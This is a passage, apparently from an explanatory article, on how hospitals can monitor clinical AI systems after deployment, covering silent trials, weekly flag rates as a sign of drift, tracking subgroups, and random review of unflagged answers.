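Recalibration doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the 54 wrong answers in the example also get 82%. Small hospitals may struggle to find enough cases and reviewers. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

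Clinicians in a silent trial don't see the AI's answers, so their decisions provide an independent comparison, unlike decisions made with a system already in use. But for the same reason, the trial can't show whether anyone would act on a flag, or whether the absence of flags would make people careless. To find out, the hospital has to introduce the system in some wards first and compare the errors that reach patients there with those in the other wards.

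### Flag rates as a sign of drift

Once the system is in use, a hospital can track how often the system flags or withholds an answer. Clinicians do not have to mark any answers for this, so the hospital can do it every week.

Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers a week and normally flags 8% of them. Chance alone will usually keep the weekly figure between about 5.4% and 10.6% (three standard errors either side of 8%). If it jumps to 14%, something has probably changed. The hospital may have opened a new clinic, a laboratory may have switched units, or the supplier may have updated the model. The jump gives the hospital a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause or whether the answers have become worse.

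A steady flag rate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When a guideline changes, a model can keep giving the old advice with the same confidence, so the error rate rises while the flag rate stays at, say, 8%. A new version of the model may be more confident in all its answers, right and wrong. The flag rate might then fall to 5%, and the hospital could mistake this for an improvement.

The overall flag rate can also hide changes in small groups. If 2% of the questions concern pregnant patients and their flag rate rises from 8% to 24%, the overall rate rises only to 8.3%, well within the normal range. Tracking each group separately would help, though with 20 such questions a week it would take some time to tell a real change from chance.

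Hospitals need to keep reviewing a random sample of the answers that the system released without a flag. If clinicians read 100 of these a month and find no serious error in a year, the rate of serious errors among them is below about 0.25% with 95% confidence, provided that the system and its patients stayed the same. The hospital can also rerun a fixed set of questions every night, as Innolitics proposes for developers, to detect whether a supplier has changed the model without notice. When a guideline changes, the hospital has to update the reference answers to those questions, or answers that recommend the old treatment will still pass the test.
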